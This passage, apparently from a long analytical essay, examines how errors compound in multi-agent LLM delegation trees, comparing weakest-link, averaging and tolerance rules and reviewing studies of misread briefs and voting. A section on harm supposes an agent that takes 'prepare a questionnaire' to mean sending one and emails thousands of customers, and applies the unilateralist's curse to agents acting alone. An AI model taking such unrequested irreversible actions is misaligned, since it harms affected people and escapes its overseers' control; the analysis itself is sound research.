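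Correlation limits flat trees as well. Anchan and Sen show that if each replica errs with probability ε and all share one outcome with probability ρ, a majority's error rate approaches ρε as the number of replicas grows, because voting removes independent mistakes but not shared ones. With an ε of 20 per cent and a ρ of 0.3, a majority vote of even a thousand replicas would be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If one agent could get below 6 per cent by thinking for longer, that would be a better use of the budget.

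Shared failures also make unanimous votes less reassuring. In one calculation, Krishnamaneni and Kurni assume that nine workers normally err 20 per cent of the time, but that in one case out of ten a common source misleads them and they err 90 per cent of the time. When all nine agree, they are then wrong 24 per cent of the time. A parent that can check only some verdicts would do better to start with unanimous ones than with close ones. If the workers instead err 80 per cent of the time when misled, it would do better to start with the close verdicts. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* attributes this kind of false agreement among language models partly to shared training data and prompts, and notes that the models may also give similar reasons for the same wrong answer.

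### Why votes need replicas

All these results about votes require replicas: the leaves must either answer the same question or hold copies of the same instruction. Von Neumann's calculation assumes three inputs that are supposed to agree, so the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are. If each input has an error rate of 5 per cent and the vote itself has an error rate of 1 per cent, the output is wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time.

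If the inputs carry different information, a single wrong one may spoil the output. Von Neumann's upper limit on the error is then the sum of the separate error rates, which is 16 per cent in this example, and it grows with every layer. A parent that combines chapters on different subjects faces this limit, although it can still take a majority vote on the meaning of "customer".

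## What lies between the two rules, and how can one tell which a job follows?

Many jobs still succeed if a few subtasks fail, but not if many do. A market report with 64 short sections is still useful if two of them are wrong, but not if 30 are. Such a job follows a tolerance rule, under which the product is sound if at least k of its n subtasks are sound. When k equals n, this is the all-or-nothing rule, and when k is 1, it is the best-shot rule. Other jobs are strict at one level of the tree and tolerant at another. One can tell which rule applies by asking what happens to the rest of the product when one part fails. The answer can differ between the quality of the agents' work and the harm they may do.

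### Allowing a few failures

If each subtask is sound with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that exactly i of the n are sound is

C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i subtasks out of n. Adding these chances for every i from k to n gives the chance of a sound product. The table does this for 64 independent subtasks that are each sound 97 per cent of the time. The last column is for the running example, a tree with a fan-out of 4 and a depth of 3 in which agents misread 1 per cent of briefs.

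| Failed subtasks the product can survive | Chance of a sound product, independent subtasks | Chance of a sound product, running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 43% |
| 1 | 42% | 71% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 87% | 81% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 95% |

Both columns have about the same average number of failures, but inherited misreadings concentrate the tree's failures in fewer runs. The tree therefore does better when the product can survive two failures or fewer, and worse when it can survive three or more.

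The tree's chance of success levels off at about 81 per cent because one misread brief at the second level spoils four leaves, and one at the top spoils 16. A product that can lose only three leaves therefore succeeds only if agents understand all 20 briefs at these two levels, which has probability 0.99^20, or 81.8 per cent. Being able to lose a fourth leaf helps much more than the third did, because the product can then survive one misread second-level brief if nothing else goes wrong. The next limit is the chance that nobody misreads a top-level brief, 0.99⁴ or 96.1 per cent, which no product can exceed unless it can lose 16 leaves.

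Tolerance also changes which briefs are most worth improving. If the product cannot survive any failure, halving the error rate for the 64 bottom briefs raises its chance of being sound from 43 to 59 per cent, while halving it for the 20 upper briefs raises that chance only to 48 per cent. If the product can survive three failures, halving the error rate for the bottom briefs raises the chance from 81 to 82 per cent, while halving it for the upper briefs raises the chance to 90 per cent.

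Voting among replicas has a similar ceiling. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, point out that copies of the last agent in a workflow cannot hide an error that all of them receive from an earlier stage. They add that the step that combines the results can itself fail. If that happens with probability v, and too many agents fail with probability Φ, the whole system fails with probability

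v + (1 − v)Φ,

which is never less than v, however many agents there are. If the top agent in the running example makes a fatal mistake in 5 per cent of the reports it assembles, a product that can survive three failed leaves is sound 77 per cent of the time instead of 81.

### Where the fragile join is

Suppose a report has eight chapters of eight sections each, and each section is independently sound 97 per cent of the time. If a chapter is sound with at most one bad section but the report needs every chapter to be sound, each chapter is sound 97.8 per cent of the time and the report about 83 per cent. If a chapter needs all its sections to be sound but the report can have one bad chapter, each chapter is sound 78 per cent of the time and the report about 46 per cent.

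The first report could survive eight bad sections if each were in a different chapter, and the second could if all eight were in the same chapter. But independent failures tend to be scattered. When exactly two sections fail, they are in different chapters 89 per cent of the time, and only the first report survives that.

The second report does better when lead agents misread their chapter briefs. If a lead agent thinks that "customers" means former customers, all eight sections of its chapter will be about the wrong people. The second report is still sound because it can lose one chapter, but the first report's allowance for a lost section doesn't help. If the lead agents misread 3 per cent of their briefs and the section writers make no mistakes, the first report is sound 78 per cent of the time and the second 98 per cent.

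Real trees have both kinds of error. With a 1 per cent error rate for every brief, the first report is sound 90 per cent of the time and the second 85 per cent. If the error rate for chapter briefs rises to 3 per cent, the first report is sound 77 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. The two are about equally likely to be sound when lead agents misread briefs twice as often as section writers do. A report that could tolerate losing one section in each chapter and also one whole chapter would be sound 99.6 per cent of the time at the original 1 per cent error rate.

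A misreading can be tolerated only where results are combined above the agent that made it. Being able to drop a section protects the product against a misreading by that section's writer, but not against one by the lead agent. Tolerance low in the tree therefore suits scattered errors, while errors inherited from an agent higher up are better handled near the top.

Tunctürk and colleagues' system tolerates errors at the level of individual hazard statements. Three models read a web page about a chemical and list its official hazard statements, and a statement stays on the final list if two of the models report it. If two models each leave out a different statement, both statements still get two votes and the final list is complete. In a vote on whole lists, only one of the three lists would have been correct.

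### Parts of uneven quality

Tolerance rules count each subtask as either sound or failed. The power mean combines subtasks that are partly successful. For n subtasks with qualities x₁ to xₙ, it is

M = [(x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)/n]^(1/r).

The number r works like a dial. When r is 1, M is the ordinary mean. As r falls, the worst subtasks count for more, and M approaches the minimum. As r rises, the best ones count for more, and M approaches the maximum. Suppose a market report has three chapters of 90 per cent quality and one of 30 per cent:

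| r | Quality of the report |
|---|---|
| Approaching minus infinity (the minimum) | 30% |
| −5 | 39% |
| −1 | 60% |
| Approaching 0 (the geometric mean) | 68% |
| 1 (the mean) | 75% |
| 5 | 85% |
| Approaching infinity (the maximum) | 90% |

Economists call this formula the CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") function, because r sets how easily one input can replace another. In *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, Cornes and Hartley (2007) used it to connect Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot rules. They call the rules on the weakest-link side of the ordinary sum "weaker-link" and those on the other side "better-shot". Their version is a weighted sum, which becomes the power mean if every weight is 1/n.

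In a weaker-link job, improving the worst parts raises the result most. A small improvement in part i raises M by (1/n)(M/xᵢ)^(1−r) times as much. When r is −1, raising the weak chapter by one percentage point raises the report's score by one point, while the same improvement to a good chapter adds only 0.11 points. With an ordinary mean, either improvement adds 0.25 points.

If r is zero or less, one worthless part makes the whole product worthless, however good the others are, so all these rules are weakest-link rules in the sense used here. When r is above zero, the product keeps some of its value. For example, a product with 63 perfect parts and one worthless one keeps 98 per cent of its value when r is 1, 97 per cent when r is 0.5 and 85 per cent when r is 0.1.

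Kremer's product rule is not a power mean, because the product falls as a job gains more slightly flawed parts, while the power mean of equally good parts stays the same however many there are. The closest power mean is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n parts' scores.

A client's preferences can help estimate r. A client who would exchange the uneven market report only for one whose four chapters are all of at least 75 per cent quality is treating the job as an average. One who would accept four chapters of 60 per cent is using an r of about −1. Asking whether a single worthless chapter would make the whole report worthless shows whether r is positive.

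### Three questions to ask about a job

A diagram of a tree does not show its combining rule. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) considers two agents that work on the same input in parallel, in a workflow that may need both results or only one. If each agent independently succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the workflow succeeds 94.1 per cent of the time when it needs both results and 99.9 per cent of the time when it needs only one.

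The kind of task doesn't determine the rule either. Fortuna and Bertalanič sort AI benchmarks by Steiner's types of group task, but they stress that the labels describe how a system combines its agents' work, not a fixed property of the benchmark. For example, they list the software test SWE-bench under the minimum rule because they assume the agents work in a strict sequence. Steiner also described a "discretionary" type, in which the group decides how to combine its members' contributions. A manager that can discard a chapter or send it back has some of this freedom.

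Three questions help classify a job. Does one bad part lower the value of the good ones? Can the parent drop a bad part? Do the parts share interfaces, so that one relies on the exact form of another? If a bad part harms the others and the parent cannot drop it, the job is weakest-link. If a bad part leaves the others intact, the job is closer to averaging. If the parent can drop a few bad parts but not many, a tolerance rule fits.

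Interfaces need a separate question because two parts can each be reasonable and still not fit together. For example, after reading the same vague brief, one agent might store prices with tax and another without. A job with 64 parts has 2,016 pairs that could clash this way, although in most jobs only some pairs interact.

| Job | Does a bad part lower the value of the good ones? | Can the parent drop it? | Do the parts share interfaces? | Usual rule |
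|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software build | Yes, if they depend on it | Rarely | Many | Weakest-link |
| Survey estimate | No, if its error is limited | Usually | Only definitions and units | Averaging |
| Literature review | Seldom | Yes, if the review admits the gap | Few | Averaging or tolerance |
| Legal filing | Often | Some arguments, but not required documents | Some | Mixed |

The same software project can follow the weakest-link rule when its code must compile and a tolerance rule afterwards. One file with an error can stop the whole program from being built. Once the program compiles, faults in its behaviour can often be tolerated. For example, a fault in a rarely used export function harms only the people who export files, and the developer can release the program without that function.

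The survey estimate is the clearest example of an averaging job, but only if no single error is enormous. Suppose 64 agents estimate spending in similar groups of companies, and one reports pounds where the others report thousands of pounds. Its figure is 1,000 times too high, so the mean is almost 17 times too high, even though the other 63 estimates are correct. If the parent checks or discards extreme figures before averaging, the job can tolerate individual errors again.

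In a literature review, one poor summary usually leaves the others as useful as before. But if the review concludes that no study has found a certain side effect, every agent must read its papers correctly, because one overlooked study can make the conclusion false. An invented source may also lead readers to doubt the accurate summaries. Which rule applies therefore depends on what the client wants to conclude from the review as well as on how the agents divide the reading.

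The parts of a legal filing can follow three different rules. Its formal requirements are weakest-link, because a missing document or a missed deadline may get the whole filing rejected. If the defence offers two independent reasons to dismiss a claim and the court needs to accept only one, the arguments follow the best-shot rule. Descriptions of background facts may be closer to averaging, unless one is false in a way that damages the client's credibility. A parent that splits up such a job should classify each piece separately.

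*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) proposes choosing a rule at each point where results merge. In its model, an agent's effective skill is its own skill multiplied by the combined quality of its inputs. The inputs combine as a product when each contributes a separate dimension, such as the logic and the style of a piece of code. They combine as a minimum when a safety-critical system requires every check to pass. They combine as a weighted mean when they differ in importance, as in a recommendation system that gives product relevance a weight of 0.6 and user sentiment 0.4.

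The choice of rule makes a large difference. If the first of two inputs is right 90 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent, their combined quality is 63 per cent as a product, 70 per cent as a minimum and 82 per cent as a weighted mean with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

Azevedo's use of the minimum is questionable because the quality scores are success rates. The V-1's designers reportedly made the same mistake of taking the lowest success rate. The minimum is correct only if the less reliable check fails whenever the more reliable one does. Azevedo calls the minimum the most fragile way to merge results, but multiplying two success rates never gives a higher result than taking their minimum.

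The proposal is still useful because it lets one tree mix several rules. Azevedo's simulations also show why an average can hide a shared weakness. When two branches relied on the same source, the average quality of the merged result fell by less than 1 per cent, but it fell by 29 per cent when the source failed. The simulations share the theory's assumptions, including that outcomes are either right or wrong. The theory covers products and minimums but not weighted means.

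### Average quality, weakest-link harm

A job can follow an averaging rule for quality and a weakest-link rule for harm. Suppose each of 64 agents researches a different group of customers and has access to the company's email account. One agent takes "prepare a questionnaire" to mean "send a questionnaire", and thousands of customers receive an unfinished draft. Their combined report loses at most 1/64 of its value, but the other 63 agents cannot unsend the emails. If each agent independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 6.2 per cent.

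Some steps are hard to undo because they involve someone else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that once an agent commits an action or transfers data to another organisation, its own organisation cannot reverse this alone. It has to rely on people or the law, which are much slower than the agents.

The same thing can happen when agents understand their instructions but misjudge whether an action is a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each forms an estimate of the action's value, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is really harmful, and each member wrongly thinks it beneficial with probability p, the chance that somebody takes it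 is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

where N is the number of members. This has the same form as the chance of at least one misreading in a tree. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one of them to do it.

Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem. The average of many independent estimates tends towards the truth, but the highest estimate moves further above it as the group grows, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. In their example, the action's true value is −1 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action beneficial, so the chance that at least one of four members acts is about 50 per cent. If the four acted only when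 their average estimate was positive, the chance of action would be 2.3 per cent. With 64 members, somebody would almost certainly act alone, while the average would almost never be positive.

Agents that know about this effect can compensate by being more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when good and bad actions are equally common and their values vary as much as the errors in estimating them. An agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. But each agent must know roughly how many others could take the same step. A leaf that sees only its own brief usually doesn't, so the parent is better placed to set the threshold or keep the decision for itself.

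Researchers disagree about how often the curse does damage in practice. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit the historical record does not support their case for more conformity. People who act alone are sometimes right when everyone else is wrong. This is a good objection to making people defer to a group, but it applies less to chance misreadings. An agent that sends a questionnaire because it misunderstood its brief has no insight that the others lack.

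Requiring everyone's consent reverses the problem, because any one member can then block a good action. Bostrom and colleagues show that such a group has the same mathematical structure as one in which any member can take a bad action. If ten reviewers must all approve an email before an agent sends it, and each independently rejects 5 per cent of good emails, together they will block about 40 per cent of good emails.

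## What do measurements of AI agent systems show?

According to one estimate from recorded runs, agents misunderstand about one brief in sixteen. At that rate, the running example's tree of 84 handoffs would almost always contain at least one misreading, although on average about 83 per cent of its leaves would be intact. In experiments, splitting a job among several agents raised accuracy by up to 81 per cent on financial analysis and lowered it by 39 to 70 per cent on a planning game. When five tax decisions all had to be right, teams of two or three workers did better than one worker or five, but the difference may be due to chance. None of these studies varied tree depth, so they do not test the formulas for deep trees.

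### How often briefs go wrong

The figure of one in sixteen comes from *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, which analyses a public collection of recorded runs called MAST-Data. Each run has labels for 14 kinds of failure. The paper assumes that a brief went off target if a run has any of the failures grouped under "inter-agent misalignment". The labels apply to whole runs, so they do not show which brief went wrong. Calculating a rate per brief also requires the number of handoffs, which was available for 1,012 runs of five systems:

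| System | Runs | Median number of handoffs | Runs with misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 429 | 4 | 63% |
| ChatDev | 330 | 14 | 62% |
| Magentic | 195 | 17 | 60% |
| AppWorld | 30 | 8 | 77% |
| HyperAgent | 28 | 4 | 82% |

Systems with more handoffs did not go wrong more often, which seems to contradict the formula 1 − (1 − q)^h for a run with h handoffs and an error rate of q per brief. The paper therefore gives each system a second source of failure that has nothing to do with the number of handoffs. If α is the chance of such a failure, a run goes wrong with probability

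1 − (1 − α)(1 − q)^h.

The estimate of q then depends only on whether longer runs of the same system go wrong more often. It is 6.1 per cent, so agents understand an estimated 93.9 per cent of briefs (95 per cent confidence interval 93.5 to 96.0). The estimate of α is zero for ChatDev and Magentic but more than one half for the other three systems. With a q of 6.1 per cent and no other failures, 59 per cent of runs with 14 handoffs and 66 per cent of runs with 17 would go wrong, which is close to what happened in ChatDev and Magentic.

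Most of the evidence comes from Magentic. In ChatDev, failures increased with the number of handoffs, but the increase could be due to chance. Nearly all MetaGPT runs had four handoffs, so the model cannot separate frequent misreading of briefs from other causes of failure. If misread briefs caused all of MetaGPT's failures, its agents would misread 22 per cent of briefs. The estimates also depend on the choice of labels, because "inter-agent misalignment" covers more than misread briefs. Counting only runs in which agents drifted from the task or ignored another agent's input lowers q to 2.3 per cent.

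These rates have very different effects on the tree with 84 handoffs and 64 leaves:

| Share of briefs that agents understand | Chance of no misreading in the tree | Expected share of intact leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 93.9% (main estimate) | 0.5% | 83% |
| 97.7% (narrower set of labels) | 14% | 93% |
| 99% (the running example) | 43% | 97% |

At the main estimate, only one run in 200 would satisfy a strict weakest-link rule. Under an averaging rule, the final product would keep 83 per cent of its value even if misread subtasks were worth nothing.

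The main estimate is pessimistic, partly because failing runs tend to produce extra handoffs. The paper also counts every off-target brief as a total loss, although a subagent that misunderstands its task usually returns something useful. If a misread leaf kept half its value, the average product would keep 91 per cent of its value. But correcting these biases would not necessarily make large weakest-link trees reliable. A clean run of this tree would be more likely than not only if agents misread fewer than about one brief in 120.

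### Most real trees are small

Few agents in everyday use run trees near this size. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* also examined 7,244 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. Agents created a subagent in 563 of the sessions, or 7.8 per cent. About three-quarters of the time they delegated, they created only one subagent, and the average was 1.49 at once. At an error rate of 6.1 per cent per brief, a round of that average size has about a 9 per cent chance of a misreading.

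The briefs averaged 2,640 characters, much longer than Anthropic's early instruction to "research the semiconductor shortage". The replies averaged 5,054 characters. Longer briefs may well lead to fewer misreadings than occurred in the MAST-Data benchmark runs, but the paper did not measure how often the coding agents misunderstood their briefs.

The odds of a coding agent delegating for the first time fell by about 3 per cent with each doubling of the material already in its context. Agents mostly delegated near the start of a session or not at all. This suggests that they weren't delegating because their context windows were filling up, since they would then have delegated more often as they gathered material. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the sessions that continue for a long time without delegating may be those with tasks that never needed it.

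### Findings lost on the way back up

A tree can also lose information when results return to the top. To estimate this loss, the same paper used recordings of a research agent that searches the web. It counted a search result as kept if the agent's next message included the result's web address or the distinctive words of its title. The agent kept 57 per cent of results from the 550 searches that returned a single result, and 36 per cent of results across all 16,082 searches.

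The paper uses the 57 per cent as the share of findings that survives each summary in a tree. This is a big assumption, because an agent reading a search result is not the same as a parent reading a child's report. The calculation also counts an irrelevant result as a loss when an agent rightly ignores it. The paper acknowledges both problems.

Multiplying 0.571 by the 0.939 for briefs gives 0.536, so each extra layer of agents would keep about 54 per cent of the findings. This calculation follows an averaging rule, because the output's value is the number of findings that reach the top agent. By this measure, adding a layer lowers that value unless summaries keep every finding.

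The paper's case for extra layers depends on a weakest-link rule. The top agent's context lasts for the whole job, so any false item that enters it stays there. Suppose a job needs 400 findings and 2 per cent of the items an agent reads are false. An agent that reads all 400 has a 0.03 per cent chance of avoiding every false item. If 20 subagents read 20 findings each and the top agent reads only their summaries, the top agent's chance is 67 per cent. This figure may be too high, because it assumes that a summary is no more likely to be false than a single finding, even though a summary can repeat an error from any of the 20 findings it covers.

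When the paper multiplies the two measures, the best design has two levels of agents for a session of median length, three for a very long one, and only nine even for a job with 10¹⁶ findings. But the weakest-link part of the calculation assumes that a single false item makes the whole job fail, which is too strict, according to the paper. If the top agent could tolerate a few false items, there would be less reason to add levels.

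### Divisible and sequential tasks

Experiments can give the same task to different arrangements of agents, whereas the recorded runs show what agents happened to do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

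In their "centralized" arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task among subagents and checks their results, as in a delegation tree of depth 1. "Independent" agents work alone, and another agent joins their answers together without comparing them. "Decentralized" agents debate with each other, and "hybrid" teams have both an orchestrator and some discussion among the subagents. The results depended heavily on the task:

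| Arrangement | Accuracy on financial analysis | Accuracy on planning game | Average over all six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35% | 57% | 47% |
| Independent | 55% | 17% | 37% |
| Centralized | 63% | 28% | 46% |
| Decentralized | 61% | 33% | 48% |
| Hybrid | 60% | 35% | 45% |

The centralized team performed 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis. One subagent could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations. A single agent had to explore these in turn and did not get far with any of them. This task is closer to an averaging or tolerance rule, because a gap in one line of research leaves the others useful.

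In the planning game, PlanCraft, agents make objects in the computer game Minecraft. A single agent can build a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs were hardly necessary. Each move relies on the one before, so the task follows a weakest-link rule. All the teams did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

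The contrast fits the two rules, but it does not separate their effect from other causes. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to coordination overhead. With a fixed token budget, messages between agents use tokens that a single agent would use for the task. A weakest-link job could fail for this reason even if no agent misread anything.

Kim and colleagues use the term "error amplification" for two different ratios. The task-level ratio is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The trace-level ratio uses the tokens in the recorded runs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The trace-level ratio is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralized teams and 17.2 for independent agents.

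Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents, and centralized teams about 1.0 times as many, based on average success rates. These task-level ratios are far below the trace-level ratio of 17.2. They could not exceed 1.9, because single agents already failed 53 per cent of tasks. The trace-level ratio by itself also had no clear relationship with accuracy once the analysis accounted for other features of the systems.

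The study's closest measure of interpretive errors is its rate of coordination failures, which include misinterpreted messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the facts. The rate was 1.8 per cent in centralized teams, 3.2 per cent in decentralized ones and 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones. Agents with more channels of communication seem to have had more chances to misunderstand each other. Communication also helped, since teams whose agents checked each other's work made 23 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents, but the two groups had about the same average success rate.

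On a web-browsing benchmark, centralized teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse, for the models of all three companies. This is evidence against Cursor's practice of using its strongest models for planning, although the planner has less influence in a tree of depth 1 than it would in a deeper one. In a separate test on the same benchmark, centralized mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

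Teams rarely helped when a single agent could already solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Developers have since released models more capable than the strongest in the study, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the threshold still holds, teams would now help on fewer tasks. The evidence is limited for the two benchmarks that cover software engineering and command-line tasks, because each arrangement was tested on only 20 tasks per benchmark.

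### Five tax decisions that must all be right

A stricter test of the weakest-link rule needs a task whose parts have separate, known answers. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) uses such a task: determining value added tax on sales between countries. For each sale, the system must classify the goods, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the supplier or the customer must account for the tax (the reverse charge). An answer counts as correct only if the country, rate, exemption, reverse charge, liable party and amount are all right.

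Santos wrote a program that generated 40 cases and their correct answers. Teams of one, two, three or five workers attempted each case five times, for 200 runs per team size. All the workers were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Every team used the same tools and followed the same five steps, and only the division of the steps among workers changed.

| Number of workers | Correct answers | Wrong runs whose first error was in the choice of country | First error in the rate | First error in the reverse charge |
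|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 83% | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 83% | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 77% | 6 | 1 | 39 |

Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of workers increased, because dividing the work changed the chance of error at each step. If every extra handoff had only added the same risk, accuracy would have fallen steadily. A single worker given all the material often chose the wrong country. Five specialised workers seldom did, but the last one had to combine records from other workers and made more mistakes.

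The results are only suggestive. Two workers beat one by 11 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 21, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Santos corrected for the four planned comparisons. The advantage of two or three workers over five could also be due to chance. A single agent without the coordinating program got 75.5 per cent right, or 76.5 per cent with a budget close to that of the two-worker team. Santos estimates that a reliable answer would require about 90 cases.

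The experiment also provides little evidence about misread briefs. An ordinary program, not a language model, assigned the steps, and each worker received fixed instructions and structured records, so no parent agent could write an ambiguous brief. Most of the errors were execution errors or came from a worker having too much or too little information.

For comparison, Santos multiplies the five steps' success rates. If the steps were independent and each was right 96.3 per cent of the time, all five would be right 83 per cent of the time. But Santos does not expect the steps to be independent. The product would be too low if errors cluster on the same hard cases, and could be too high if errors arise in handoffs. The paper reports where each wrong run first failed but not how often every step was right, so its results don't show whether the product is too low or too high.

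Runs on the same case tended to succeed or fail together. The confidence intervals are about one and a half times as wide as they would be for 200 independent runs, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 between two runs on the same case. A majority vote among such replicas would therefore correct fewer errors than the formula for independent votes predicts.

In another test, Santos replaced one step's record with a false one that had the right format. Every answer would have been wrong if the false record had not been corrected, but 41 per cent were correct with one worker, 35 per cent with two or three, and 31 per cent with five. The systems replaced about 78 per cent of the false records, but the replacements could also be wrong, and later workers had sometimes already used the false record. The steps are therefore not independent, because an error at one can cause errors at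 the next. The automatic checks gave little protection, because they tested whether a record was complete and consistent with the rule it cited, not whether it was true.

Interruptions did much less damage than false records. When Santos forced a worker to time out, most teams' results barely changed. The one-worker team improved from 72 to 88 per cent, apparently because it redid the whole job several times until the result passed the checks. It used almost three times as many tokens.

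### Search questions with a separate score for each part

*Lost in Delegation* tested search systems on a task that follows the averaging rule. Most questions asked for several separate facts, such as the publication years of five books. The score was the share of facts the system got right, so one wrong year did not affect the credit for the other four.

The study compared a single agent that searched the web with a parent agent that could only brief subagents to search. It tested four models on questions about books, Nobel Prize winners, economic growth and new products. Some of the facts were older than the models' knowledge cutoff (the date their training data ends), and some were newer.

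| Facts | Single agent | Parent had to delegate | Parent could choose whether to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than the cutoff | 77% | 77% | 74% |
| Newer than the cutoff | 75% | 66% | 64% |

Delegation had little effect on accuracy for facts that the parent might already know, but it lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points for newer facts. One cause was that parents added details to their briefs that the person had not supplied. For example, GPT-5 had to find the publication year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but it told a subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title by the band Lord Huron. The subagent correctly replied 2015, which was the wrong answer to the original question.

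In this example, the parent misread the person's request and wrote that mistake into the brief, which the subagent read correctly. The baseline count of 84 handoffs leaves out such errors. They do less damage here than when a top agent misunderstands the whole job, because the parent can be wrong about one book and still be right about the next four.

The added details were often wrong. When GPT-5 delegated a question about a new book and specified whether the title was a book, a film or a song, it was right only 4 to 6 per cent of the time. As a single agent, it was right 63 per cent of the time in its first search, and it could detect mistakes from the results. Subagents did not always correct the parent, even when they found contrary evidence. One subagent, briefed about a film called *The Calamity Club*, came across the 2026 novel of that name three times in its search results but still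 guessed 1913, and the parent accepted the answer.

Forbidding parents to add details could also do harm. For older books, a parent can often name the author correctly, which helps a subagent find the right title. A safer brief might quote the person's own words and mark any additions as guesses, but the study did not test this.

Delegation also made it harder to recover from failed searches. When a website blocked access, single agents answered about 73 per cent of the affected items correctly, compared with 54 per cent when the parent had to delegate. Telling subagents to report such failures gave mixed results. On questions about recent economic growth, GPT-5's accuracy when it had to delegate rose from 35 to 44 per cent, still far below the 89 per cent it reached as a single agent. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 73 to 64 per cent.

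The same errors would matter much more under a weakest-link rule. For the newer books, GPT-5 got 91 per cent of the years right as a single agent and 60 per cent when it had to delegate. If all five years had to be right and the errors were independent, the chance of getting them all right would fall from 62 to 8 per cent. Errors within one question may well cluster, which would make both chances higher.

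At least one model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight conditions, though it was usually the weakest of the four as a single agent. The samples were small, with only 20 questions about new books, and the parent and its subagents were always copies of one model.

### Long tasks for a single agent

A single agent faces a weakest-link problem of its own if it has to complete many steps and one failure ruins the job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, argued that METR's data fit a simple model in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The chance of success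 on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is the same as (1 − ε)^E for a tree, with minutes in place of handoffs. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25 per cent of two-hour tasks. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, it would need tasks of no more than 19 minutes, and to succeed 99 per cent of the time, tasks of about 52 seconds.

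Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one subtask fails the whole task. This explanation predicts the observed pattern, but the pattern does not prove it. If some long tasks are easier per minute than others, the average across tasks can hide a hazard that rises during each task.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge needed for a long but simple task, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering were much less affected.

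Errors that cause further errors matter more under an averaging rule than under a strict weakest-link rule. Suppose an agent performs 100 steps with a 1 per cent chance of error at each. It makes one error on average and gets every step right 37 per cent of the time. If the chance of error rises to 10 per cent per step after the first error, the agent still gets every step right 37 per cent of the time, so its success rate under the weakest-link rule does not change. But the average number of errors rises to 4.3, which more than quadruples the loss under the averaging rule.

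An agent can also become less reliable because it has more to read. In 600 recorded research tasks, *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* compared sources that the agent found when it had 6 to 12 chances left to consult a source. The agent went on to use 11 per cent of the new sources when its context held no more than about 15 sources, and 3 per cent when it held more than 250. An agent that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many. In Anchan and Sen's ledger test, a series of fresh agents beat one agent working alone, which is consistent with this.

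Neither of these 2026 results directly tests Ord's model, because neither measures how success varies with the time a task takes a human. But if an agent's hazard rises as its context fills, a half-life estimated from short tasks will overstate its reliability on long ones.

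## Can redundancy protect a weakest-link tree, and at what cost?

Redundancy can protect a weakest-link tree if several agents do each subtask independently and a vote picks one result before the parent joins the parts. A larger tree needs only slightly more agents per subtask. In 2025, a system built this way made more than a million moves in a puzzle without a mistake. But if an agent misreads its brief, every replica below it works from the misreading. In the running example, replicating the leaves could raise the chance of a product free of misreadings from 43 to at most 82 per cent, the figure for perfect leaves.

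### Vote first, then join

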